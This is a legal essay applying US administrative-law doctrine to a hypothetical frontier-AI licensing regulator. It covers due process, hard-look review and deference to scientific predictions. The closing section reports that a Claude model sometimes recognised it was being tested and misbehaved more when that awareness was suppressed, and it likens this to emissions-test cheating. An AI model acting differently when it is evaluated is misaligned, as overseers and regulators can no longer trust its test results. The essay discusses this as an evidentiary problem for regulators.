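The Constitution bars the government from taking "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that officials should have given him a hearing before they stopped his disability benefits. The Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge. He had been able to see the evidence and reply in writing, and he would receive back payments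 if he won a later hearing.

A developer must first show that it has a protected interest. A company that holds a licence almost certainly has one. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. A company still applying for a licence has a weaker claim, because a hope of getting one isn't property. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has an interest in a model that doesn't exist yet. Once the model exists, the developer could say that it owns a valuable product that the order stops it from selling.

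Suppose a regulator learns on Thursday that a licensed model due for release on Monday gives detailed help with making a pathogen, and it wants to stop the release. The developer's interest is large and, unlike Eldridge's, might be impossible to restore. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't allow money damages, so a company that lost three months to a rival couldn't recover the revenue from the government under that Act. The risk of a mistake is also real. The tester might have used a version without its final safeguards, or misjudged whether the model's instructions would work. The developer could point that out in a day, so a short written reply would be useful and cause little delay. The public interest in preventing the release is strong, but the regulator can protect it and still hear from the developer before Monday.

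A court would therefore probably expect the regulator to share its findings on Thursday or Friday and consider a reply over the weekend. If the developer were about to publish the model's weights within the hour, the regulator could act before hearing from it, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to seize spoiled food before holding a hearing. Mark and Scher think the case for acting first is even stronger for uncontrollable AI, since it could do far more harm. But an inspector can usually tell that food is rotten, while experts may disagree about what a model can do. That makes a mistake more likely, which is a reason to hear the developer quickly, even if the hearing has to come after the regulator acts.

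New York suspended a racehorse trainer after his horse failed a drug test. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing, but had violated due process by not guaranteeing him a prompt hearing afterwards. An emergency order against a model would have the same weakness if the developer had to wait months to contest it.

### Seeing the unclassified evidence

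Companies keep the right to respond even when a decision concerns national security. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm companies in Oregon with sites near a US Navy installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, issued temporary orders restricting the project, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met officials and answered their questions, but it never saw the evidence against it.

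In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that it could review how the President reached his decision to block Ralls's purchase, even though the statute barred courts from reviewing the decision itself. The court ruled that Ralls had a right to notice, to the unclassified evidence and to a chance to rebut it before the President acted. Officials could withhold classified material, and the President didn't have to disclose his own thinking on sensitive questions. A trial judge later ordered the Committee (CFIUS) to share its unclassified findings, accept a written rebuttal and send the President an updated recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The parties settled in 2015.

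*Ralls* would be especially useful to a developer facing an export-control directive like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Congress has exempted such directives from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but a due process claim comes from the Constitution. The government might reply that Ralls already owned the wind farm companies when it lost them. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* points out that this was unusual, since CFIUS reviews most deals before they close. A ban on a model that customers already use looks more like *Ralls* than a ban on one still in training does.

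Classification is the bigger problem. If a decision rested mainly on the classified hacking test under Executive Order 14409, the developer might receive only a general description and have little to rebut.

### When a skipped step doesn't matter

An agency that admits a procedural error, as the government did in Anthropic's California case, doesn't automatically lose. Under the Act, courts must take account of "prejudicial error", and the Supreme Court held in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) that the challenger normally has to show harm. If a regulator closed a comment period a day early but every developer had already filed, the error would have harmed nobody.

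Courts are much less forgiving when an agency skips notice and comment altogether. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to make sugar growers identify new arguments they would have raised, because agencies could skip notice and comment whenever they liked if challengers had to do this. Hiding one study is an intermediate case, in which the developer would usually need to explain how it would have challenged the study.

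In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration had told makers of flavoured e-cigarettes that their marketing plans would be critical to their applications, then refused the applications without considering the plans. The agency argued that the error was harmless because it had found similar plans inadequate before. The Supreme Court left that question open and sent it back to the appeals court. An AI regulator that asked for a safety case and refused a licence without reading it could face the same dispute. It might argue that the model's test results justified refusal anyway, but a judge who accepted that argument too readily would be making the licensing decision in the regulator's place.

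Due process claims can be stronger on this point. In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit found a clear violation even though it was uncertain whether more process would have changed the President's mind.

### Whether rulemaking is too slow for AI

Mark and Scher argue that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for frontier models. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. That adds up to between 210 and 240 days, not counting research or drafting, and comment on a complex rule can last 180 days. A regulator that wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, though the stages they list add up to 268 if the final review is included. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this process.

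The objection is serious, but some of these delays don't come from the law that courts enforce. Presidents created White House review by executive order, and a President can shorten it. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period. Mark and Scher also say the agency must respond to every comment, while the Congressional Research Service mentions only a duty to respond to significant comments. Separately, researchers have some measurements of how much judicial review itself slows agencies.

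More importantly, the regulator wouldn't need a new rule for each model. If the statute set a general standard, such as "unreasonable risk", the regulator could refuse a licence in an individual decision within days. Delay is a greater problem for the detailed standards that tell developers in advance what to test and which results are acceptable. An agency could update those standards faster in several ways.

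The agency could issue an interim rule immediately and take comments afterwards. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld two final rules issued this way, which created religious and moral exemptions from contraceptive insurance requirements. The Court found that the interim rules had given adequate notice of the final ones and, citing *Vermont Yankee*, refused to add a test of whether officials had kept an open mind. But the agency still needs good cause, or permission from Congress, to issue an interim rule before taking comments. Permission with an expiry date would be safer than relying on good cause, and would stop a temporary rule from becoming permanent by neglect.

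An agency could also write the safety goal into a rule and leave the testing details to a technical body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The details can change quickly as long as they remain advice. If developers must follow them, the agency usually has to adopt a specific edition, and adopting a later one requires a new rule. If the technical body is private, the agency must also keep the final decision for itself. The agency could accept the latest standard as one way to meet the goal and let developers prove safety by other means, but a court might treat that standard as binding if the agency never accepted anything else.

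The regulator would handle predictable change best by updating thresholds under a published method. It would take comments once on a formula, such as one that adjusts a computing threshold for measured improvements in algorithms, and then publish each new figure. Agencies already adjust many civil penalties for inflation this way, under a statute that excuses them from taking comments each year. The approach works only while the update is close to arithmetic. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than inflation, so developers would dispute the inputs. A regulator that replaced the formula because models had developed a new kind of dangerous ability would be making a new rule.

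## Testing the regulator's reasons

A regulator that has the power to act and follows the required steps must still show that it reasoned properly. Most of the law on that duty goes back to a 1983 dispute over car restraints, in which a safety agency had to explain why it was abandoning a rule it had expected to save thousands of lives a year.

### The airbag case

In 1966 Congress told the Transportation Department to set practicable safety standards for cars. The department's highway safety agency began by requiring seatbelts, but too few people wore them. It then turned to passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without any effort on their part. The two kinds were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which run from the door and close around the occupant.

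Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 rulemaking notices in which officials imposed, amended, dropped or revived the requirement for passive restraints in cars. In 1977 the agency estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. It ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic belts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. As late as July 1980, it expected the devices to save 9,000 more lives a year once every car had them.

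In 1981, under a new administration and with the car industry in trouble, the agency rescinded the rule before it took effect. It still thought the technology worked, but it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars when it issued the rule in 1977. Manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and people could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The rule needed to raise belt use by about 13 points to justify its cost of roughly $1 billion, and the agency said it could not reliably predict a rise of even five. It also feared that an expensive, ineffective rule would turn the public against safety regulation.

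Insurance companies, including State Farm, sued. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts didn't work, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, but "not one sentence" of its explanation discussed that option. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons against it in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the agency had not given those reasons itself. The carmakers also invoked *Vermont Yankee*, arguing that the Court was dictating the agency's procedures. Justice White replied that the Court required no particular procedure, only some consideration of a device that the existing rule already allowed.

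The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. In Volkswagen Rabbits, belt use averaged 84% with automatic belts and 34% with manual ones. The agency discounted these figures because the Rabbits had a device that stopped them starting with the belt undone, and because their buyers were not typical drivers. The majority left that judgement to the agency's expertise. But it thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and many of them might leave an automatic belt attached. The agency could act under uncertainty, but it had to explain why the available evidence justified dropping the rule without first looking for more.

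Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found the explanation adequate. He added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, agrees with him and describes the majority's ruling as "right test; wrong result".

The agency lost the case for ignoring the option of an airbags-only rule, but the Court sent the matter back without ordering it to adopt one. According to LSU Law's teaching notes, the department issued a new rule in 1984 that required automatic belts or airbags in all cars after 1989, subject to an exception. The Justice Department explained in a later brief that carmakers could still choose between the two.

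### Four ways to fail

White listed four failings that normally make a rule arbitrary and capricious. To illustrate them, suppose a statute requires a regulator to license frontier models unless they pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. For example, the regulator refuses a licence because the model would put translators out of work.
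- The agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". The regulator lets a developer publish a model's weights because its safeguards are strong, and never considers whether users could remove them.
- The agency's explanation contradicts the evidence before it. The regulator says that the model reliably refuses to help with pathogens, but its own testers got that help in 30 of 50 attempts.
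- The decision is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it. The regulator refuses a licence to one model as too dangerous and, on the same day, licenses an identical copy with the same safeguards.

The word "entirely" gives regulators some protection. White said that an agency need not consider every alternative anyone could imagine. The airbag option mattered because the agency had already approved airbags and still thought they worked. If an AI regulator's rules already included the option of limiting a model's release to vetted customers, the regulator would have to consider that option before banning a model outright. It probably wouldn't have to consider an experimental safeguard that nobody had mentioned. Earlier the same month, in the nuclear case *Baltimore Gas*, the Court had told judges to be most deferential when reviewing scientific predictions.

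### Rules about the reasons an agency gives

The lawyers' late arguments failed in *State Farm* because a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Supreme Court rejected the order because the commission had misread judge-made law about managers' duties. The commission then reached the same result based on its own statutory powers, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. An AI regulator that refused a licence because of a faulty biology test could not defend the refusal in court with the results of a hacking test, but it could make a new decision based on those results.

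An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then began treating them as indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the new policy in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), because an agency doesn't have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. Justice Scalia also accepted that an agency doesn't have to supply data that nobody can obtain. That would help an AI regulator, which can't run an experiment in which someone builds a weapon.

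An agency that changes a policy must also weigh people's reliance on the old one. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the department had ended a programme that let about 700,000 people brought to the United States as children stay and work there. The Court held, five to four, that the decision was arbitrary. The department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and other benefits, an omission much like the one in *State Farm*. It had also ignored the people who had started degrees, careers and businesses in reliance on the programme. The department could have decided that other concerns mattered more, but only after weighing these interests.

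An AI regulator that withdrew a model's licence would likewise have to consider the hospitals and software companies that had built products on the model. A developer that sold a model without a required licence, because the regulator wasn't enforcing the rule, would have a much weaker reliance claim. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes the Court's statement that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest".

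Finally, the stated reasons must be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary wanted to ask about citizenship on the census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Court thought the evidence could support his choice. But documents showed that he had decided to add the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his department had looked for an agency to make the request. Five justices called his explanation "contrived" and sent the decision back to his department.

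Bolinder considers that ruling a mistake because officials are allowed to have political motives as long as their stated reasons hold up. He notes that the Court has not repeated it. Judges normally presume that officials acted properly, and look behind the stated reasons only when there is a strong showing of bad faith. They do sometimes look behind them, and in the Anthropic litigation one court found that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext.

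### Three recent cases

Judges differ widely in how strictly they apply these rules. Wildermuth traces the strict version to the 1960s and 1970s, when D.C. Circuit judges began to fear that industries had captured their regulators. The Supreme Court seemed to settle on a milder version in the 2000s, but its decisions since 2019 have varied.

| | *FCC v. Prometheus* (2021) | *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) | *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) |
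|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's decision | Relaxed limits on owning several local media outlets | Imposed one ozone plan on 23 states | Refused to authorise flavoured e-cigarettes |
| Main objection | Poor data on ownership by women and minorities | No proper answer to an objection about costs | Evidence requirements changed after companies applied |
| Court's approach | Accepted a prediction based on incomplete data | Demanded a specific answer | Read vague guidance in the agency's favour |
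| Result | Agency won, 9–0 | Agency lost, 5–4, at a preliminary stage | Agency largely won, 9–0 |

In *Prometheus*, the Federal Communications Commission had little data on how its new rules would affect ownership by women and minorities. It had asked the public for evidence and received nothing that showed likely harm. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require agencies to commission their own studies, and that the commission had made a reasonable prediction from the evidence it had. But Wildermuth points out that the justices spent several pages on the data before they accepted the commission's conclusion, so their review was not superficial.

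The EPA got much less latitude in *Ohio*. It planned to reject 23 states' proposals for controlling ozone that drifts across state borders, and to replace them with a single federal plan. Commenters warned that the EPA's cost calculations assumed all 23 states would take part (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, *Summer 2026 Update*, 2026). Courts then put some of the rejections on hold. The EPA went ahead, adding a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. The majority held that this clause showed that the EPA knew about the problem, but did not explain why the same limits still made sense with fewer states.

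Justice Barrett's dissent makes the ruling look harsh. She argued that the EPA had based its limits on nationwide industry data, so the number of states probably didn't matter, and that nobody had shown the limits would have been different with fewer states. The majority replied that the government had not made those arguments. Wildermuth suspects that the EPA's hurried timetable also made the justices sense that something was wrong. An AI regulator could face a similar objection if it justified a costly safeguard by assuming that every leading developer would adopt it, and several then won exemptions.

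### The e-cigarette applications

*Wages and White Lion* is the closest parallel to AI licensing. Companies needed permission to sell a product, the regulator applied a broad safety standard to new and disputed evidence, and its views developed while applications were pending.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". For e-cigarettes, the FDA must weigh the smokers who might give up cigarettes against the young people who might start using nicotine. The statute lets the FDA rely on well-controlled studies or other "valid scientific evidence" that it finds sufficient.

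In 2018 and 2019, FDA officials told companies that they would not necessarily need new clinical trials or long-term studies. They also warned that a review of published research was weaker evidence, and that any substitute for a trial had to be rigorous. By the deadline in September 2020, more than 500 companies had applied for over 6.5 million products. In July 2021 an internal FDA memo called the lack of a randomised trial, or of a study following the same users over time, a "fatal flaw". A second memo, on 17 August, allowed other strong evidence, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later. The FDA began refusing applications around then, but did not adopt its final rule on what they must contain until October.

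The two companies in the case had submitted a literature review, which found too little evidence to say whether flavours help people stop smoking. One of them, Vapetasia, added a survey in which 83% of respondents said that e-cigarettes had helped them quit. The FDA refused both companies because they had no reliable evidence that fruit and dessert flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did. *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* (Howe) reports that the Fifth Circuit accused the agency of a "regulatory switcheroo". According to *Justices Side With FDA on E-Cigarettes in New Fifth Circuit Snub* (Robinson, 2025), no other appeals court had agreed with such a challenge, so companies began taking their cases to the Fifth Circuit.

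Under Justice Alito's opinion, which Hickman and colleagues reproduce at length, a court first decides whether the agency changed its position. If it did, the court checks that the agency knew it was doing so, gave good reasons and considered serious reliance on the old position. The FDA won on the scientific evidence at the first step, because it had never promised that any particular kind of evidence would be enough. The companies said the FDA had secretly applied the "fatal flaw" memo. The FDA denied using any of the internal memos, and the Court accepted this because the companies had no strong evidence of bad faith. The Court left only the FDA's failure to read the marketing plans for the lower court to consider.

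Suppose an AI regulator asks for "rigorous evidence" that a model gives no serious help with biological weapons, and a developer submits benchmark scores. The regulator refuses the licence because it wants a controlled trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't. The developer would probably lose under *Wages*, because the regulator never said that benchmarks would be enough. The developer would have a much better case if the published guidance had said that no trial was necessary, because the regulator would then have to acknowledge the change, justify it and consider what the developer had spent in reliance on the guidance.

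This gives regulators a reason to keep their guidance vague, much as SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The FDA won even though Alito described it as "unable or unwilling" to specify what applicants had to provide. It is also hard to say when departing from guidance becomes arbitrary because, as Wildermuth notes, guidance isn't supposed to bind an agency.

But an AI regulator might get less sympathy than the FDA did. The FDA had millions of products to assess, and said it had not read the marketing plans "for the sake of efficiency". A regulator with a dozen applications a year could hardly give efficiency as its reason for not reading a safety case.

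### Whether hard look fits the 1946 Act

Pierce takes seriously the case for cutting back the duty to give reasons, which depends on what "arbitrary" meant before the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Bolinder relies on a 1936 opinion about telephone companies' accounts, in which Justice Cardozo wrote that a decision is arbitrary only if it appears to be "the expression of a whim rather than an exercise of judgment". But Cardozo also went through the objections one by one and looked for a rational answer to each. Bolinder concludes that the *State Farm* test is faithful to the Act as long as judges apply it lightly.

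Other scholars disagree about the test itself. Wildermuth cites Kathryn Kovacs, who considers hard look review inconsistent with the compromise Congress reached in 1946. John Duffy and Evan Bernick defend it as law that Congress authorised judges to develop when it wrote such vague words. Hickman and Pierce defend it on more practical grounds, arguing that a court can't tell whether an agency stayed within its statute unless the agency explains how its decision follows from the statute and the data. This is a good argument for requiring an explanation, but it doesn't settle how good the explanation has to be.

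The evidence on how judges use the test is mixed. Miles and Sunstein found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Republican appointees did the reverse. Bolinder uses this to argue that courts should review agency decisions less strictly. He also cites Gersen and Vermeule, who found that agencies lost only 13% of the 64 arbitrariness challenges the Supreme Court decided between *State Farm* and 2016. Agencies have done much worse in the appeals courts, so that figure offers a regulator little reassurance unless the Supreme Court hears its case.

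Mendelson's *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears* (2024) criticises recent doctrine for a different reason, arguing that the duty to consider "generalized reliance" is unwieldy and helps courts block changes of policy. The duty would be a real burden for an AI regulator, which would need to revise its tests and thresholds often and would upset someone's plans each time. *Fox* and *Wages* suggest that the burden is manageable if the regulator admits what it is changing and avoids promising that its current tests are permanent.

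Review has not clearly become stricter since *Loper Bright*. The Court decided *Ohio* the day before that ruling, and Bolinder doesn't think *Ohio* raised the standard, because in the majority's view the EPA had given no explanation at all. Wildermuth sees no clear signal either way, and allows that *Wages* may prove an outlier for a Court increasingly suspicious of agencies. The agencies' wins in *Wages* and the 2025 railway case are some evidence against a general tightening, but two cases can't establish a trend. This test probably decides more disputes now, since courts can no longer resolve them by deferring to an agency's reading of its statute.

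*Loper Bright* may also have narrowed the rule about changes of position. In a 2026 case, the D.C. Circuit said that *Loper Bright* had undermined challenges to an agency's change in how it reads a statute. If a statute has one best reading, the agency's reasons for switching readings matter much less. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the rule survives. An AI regulator would still have to explain why it had raised a danger threshold, even if it no longer had to explain why it had changed its reading of "model".

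### Procedure or substance

The best argument for calling this review procedural is that the agency still makes the choice. The Securities and Exchange Commission ultimately prevailed after losing the first round of *Chenery*, and Rehnquist noted in *State Farm* that the agency in that case could still rescind the whole rule if it found a rational explanation.

The best argument for calling this review substantive comes from *Vermont Yankee*, which held that courts may not invent procedures for agencies. If the duty to consider airbags had been a procedure, the Court could not have imposed it. White avoided that problem by treating the failure to consider them as a defect in the decision itself. Judges also have to make judgements about the subject to apply the test, because they can't say that an agency ignored an "important aspect of the problem" without deciding what is important about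 car safety, or about a frontier model.

Legally, the substantive label is more accurate, because section 706 lists arbitrary decisions and procedural errors as separate grounds. In practice, whether the review is procedural or substantive depends on which failing the court finds. A regulator that overlooked an alternative can often consider it, explain why it is worse and keep its decision. But if a regulator licensed a model as safe when its own testers had repeatedly got help with a pathogen, the regulator will need new evidence or a different decision.

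## Judging disputed science and predictions of risk

A developer may argue that a regulator got the science wrong even if the regulator considered every alternative and answered every objection. Judges have long disagreed about how closely they should examine such disputes. The best-known exchange on this question took place in 1976 between two judges who voted the same way.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

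In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Everyone accepted that lead is poisonous in high doses and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorb lead from food, and some children swallow old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm done by cars. A study of seven cities found no significant link between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. The EPA discounted that result because diets differ between cities, and gave more weight to comparisons within one area. In one neighbourhood, women who lived less than four metres from a major highway had 32% more lead in their blood than women who lived further back.

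In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), refiners and makers of lead additives challenged an EPA rule limiting lead in gasoline. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule, but the full court reheard the case and upheld it, five to four. The majority pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unharmed. The EPA could therefore act on a significant risk without proving that car emissions had already made anyone ill.

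Chief Judge Bazelon agreed, but wrote separately about the panel's mistake in going through the medical studies and declaring that the EPA had misjudged them. He thought judges with opposing views would each produce a simple, plausible account of evidence they didn't understand. He called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" "dangerously unreliable". He thought courts would do more good by making agencies follow a process that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public.

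Judge Leventhal replied that this amounted to no substantive review in technical cases. Courts had let Congress give agencies broad powers partly because judges would check how the agencies used them. He said that judges already learn enough engineering to decide patent cases, and that reviewing an agency is easier because they don't have to find the right answer themselves. They need only enough background to tell whether the agency's reasoning is irrational. He thought judges should show restraint in this review but not abandon it.

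Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed less than their opinions suggested. Both thought the panel had overstepped, and Bazelon accepted that a court could sometimes find a scientific decision irrational. The Supreme Court rejected the additional procedures Bazelon favored two years later in *Vermont Yankee*. Leventhal also supported procedural requirements. The D.C. Bar describes him as the main author of the requirements that agencies disclose the data behind a rule and answer significant comments.

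Current law therefore mostly follows Leventhal's approach, under which judges are supposed to read the evidence. But the approach assumes that a judge can learn enough in a few months and will notice if they haven't. The *Ethyl* panel presumably did not realize that it had misunderstood the studies.

### How a court takes a prediction apart

Leventhal had already illustrated his point in a case about car emissions. Congress had required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models. Manufacturers could get a one-year extension if they established that the technology needed to comply wasn't available. In 1972 the EPA refused the extension to five manufacturers, including Ford, General Motors and Chrysler.

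The manufacturers and their suppliers had run about 500 test cars. Only one had met the standard, and none had covered the 50,000 miles for which a car had to keep meeting it. The EPA dealt with this by predicting what the cars would do, using a formula:

50,000-mile emissions = 4,000-mile emissions × deterioration factor

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Leventhal (1973) examined the inputs one at a time. Most of his objections have obvious counterparts in AI model testing.

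| What the EPA did | What troubled the court | A similar step in testing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Fords a deterioration factor of about 0.8, so they became cleaner with age | The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5, and the EPA didn't explain the difference | Assuming that users will never get more out of a model than its testers did |
| Dropped some high readings from a Chrysler, blaming malfunctions | Ordinary drivers' cars malfunction too | Leaving out runs in which the safeguards failed for an unusual reason |
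| Assumed that converters tested mainly on Fords would work as well in General Motors cars | The EPA gave no grounds for the assumption | Applying an earlier model's results to its successor |
| Gave no margin of error | The academy had put the uncertainty in the manufacturers' data at 20% to 30% | Reporting one score from a handful of attempts |

The EPA's prediction rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car. The EPA argued that a single working light bulb is enough to prove the principle of electric light. Leventhal answered that nobody had yet seen the technology in this case work.

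He accepted that an agency may make predictions. But this prediction contradicted the only real test results, so the EPA had to give "a reasoned presentation" of why its method was reliable. The statute put the burden of proof on the manufacturers, but the EPA still had to justify its method because they had already handed over all the available data. A developer that must prove its model safe could make the same argument once it has given the regulator the results of every test it ran.

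Leventhal also compared the harm that each possible error would do. Giving the companies an extra year would add little pollution. If the EPA refused the extra year and then had to relax the standard at the last minute, Ford, which was ahead, would have built worse-performing cars to meet a limit that its slower rivals escaped. This reasoning favoured the companies, but under a different statute and facts it could favour caution. In *Ethyl*, where the statute directed the EPA to prevent danger, the court let it act on much less certain evidence.

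The court gave the EPA 60 days to reconsider instead of ordering the suspension itself, and the agency granted the extra year in April 1973. Bazelon agreed with sending the case back, but said he didn't know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to judge the method. He objected that the manufacturers had no chance to challenge it before the EPA made its decision. The agency published its technical appendix more than two months later.

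### The waste that would never leak

Ten years later, the Supreme Court reviewed a prediction much less strictly. After *Vermont Yankee*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, revised the rule on nuclear waste. Under the revised rule, licensing boards still had to assume that no long-lived waste would ever escape from a repository deep in a bed of salt once it was closed, though no such repository existed. An appeals court struck down this "zero release" assumption because the commission admitted the assumption was uncertain but wouldn't let that uncertainty affect any reactor's licence.

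O'Connor (1983) reversed that ruling for a unanimous Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*. She noted that the commission had made the zero-release assumption only to help estimate the environmental effects of running a reactor, and that separate programmes dealt with how and where to store the waste. Other entries in the same table overstated releases, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gas in the fuel would escape before the repository closed. Finally, the commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and a court reviewing that kind of judgement "must generally be at its most deferential".

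The rest of the opinion narrows the last point, which government lawyers like to quote alone. Nobody in the case seriously disputed that the waste would probably stay in place. The objectors complained about how the commission handled the uncertainty, but the commission had been open about it. It had discussed water, earthquakes, meteor strikes and people digging into the site, and its staff had modelled where contaminated water would go.

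An AI regulator could copy much of this. It might balance an optimistic assumption about how users will behave with a pessimistic one, such as that determined attackers will defeat every safeguard. But a finding that a model is safe to release is the licensing decision itself, so the regulator couldn't describe it as one entry in a larger table. The losing side would also challenge the prediction directly, which the objectors in *Baltimore Gas* did not.

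### What the railway ruling adds

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) is the Supreme Court's strongest recent statement on deference to technical work. The case concerned a 3,600-page environmental study of a railway, which the Surface Transportation Board finished after holding six public meetings and receiving more than 1,900 comments. Justice Kavanaugh criticized some courts for becoming "aggressive" in policing such studies. He told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on how long, deep and detailed a study should be, and not to "micromanage" choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". His opinion had a majority of five, and the other three justices who took part agreed only with the result.

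Lawyers disagree about how much the Court's decision in *Seven County* changed the standard of review. Columbia Law School's paper *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Robert Glicksman's comment in the *George Washington Law Review* was sharper, with a title about how suddenly "sweeping deference" became a bedrock principle.

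How far the ruling applies depends on the kind of statute involved. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study environmental effects but lets them approve harmful projects. Kavanaugh called it "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". An agency that omits something from its study has written an incomplete report, but it hasn't broken any limit on pollution. A statute that forbids licences for models posing an unreasonable risk would limit what the regulator can approve, so a regulator that ignored a serious danger would not have made the finding the statute requires.

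One part of the reasoning doesn't suit AI licensing. The board could leave out the effects of extra oil drilling because drilling was a separate project that it had no power to control. Misuse by other people would be one of the main reasons for licensing an AI model, yet a developer might argue that the regulator should leave it out too, because criminals who use the model act separately and the regulator doesn't control them.

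The general advice about detail carries over better, because Kavanaugh drew it partly from ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious cases, including *State Farm*, and because every safety regulator has to decide when to stop testing. A regulator that had run four rounds of biology tests and explained why it stopped would probably not have to run a fifth.

### AI evaluations as evidence

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on how it had tested the model. A judge reading the card would have found a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, while those who could also use the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. Anthropic gave each figure a margin of 13 points either way.

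The model's users did about 2.5 times as well. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. It judged the result too close to rule out danger and released the model with stricter safeguards.

At the extremes of the margins of error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3, which runs from harmless to well above the danger line of 2.8. A judge following *International Harvester* would also ask where the 2.8 came from and how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory. If a regulator had relied on this trial, a court would probably have accepted either a refusal or a licence with conditions, provided the regulator acknowledged this range and explained which mistake it was more concerned to avoid. The court should not have accepted a decision justified only by the statement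 that 2.5 is less than 2.8.

Tests like this can also understate what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts, connect the model to other software or train it further. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding a margin for this. Their sample safety case allows for a year of improvement in prompting and supporting software, and expires once the model improves beyond that allowance. The margin serves the same purpose as the EPA's deterioration factor, and a regulator would have to defend it in the same way, though there is little data on how large it should be.

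A model that recognises a test is a worse problem, because its test results become less reliable. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model rarely deceived people, but could not rule out that this was partly because it knew it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that awareness, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

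Courts and regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Nobody programmed Claude to cheat, but a regulator has much the same reason to check whether its behaviour in tests matches its behaviour in ordinary use. A judge who can't say how much a good test result is worth can still ask whether the regulator looked for such a gap and what it did about any it found. If the regulator knew that the model could recognise tests and didn't mention this in its decision, it would have overlooked an important aspect of the problem.

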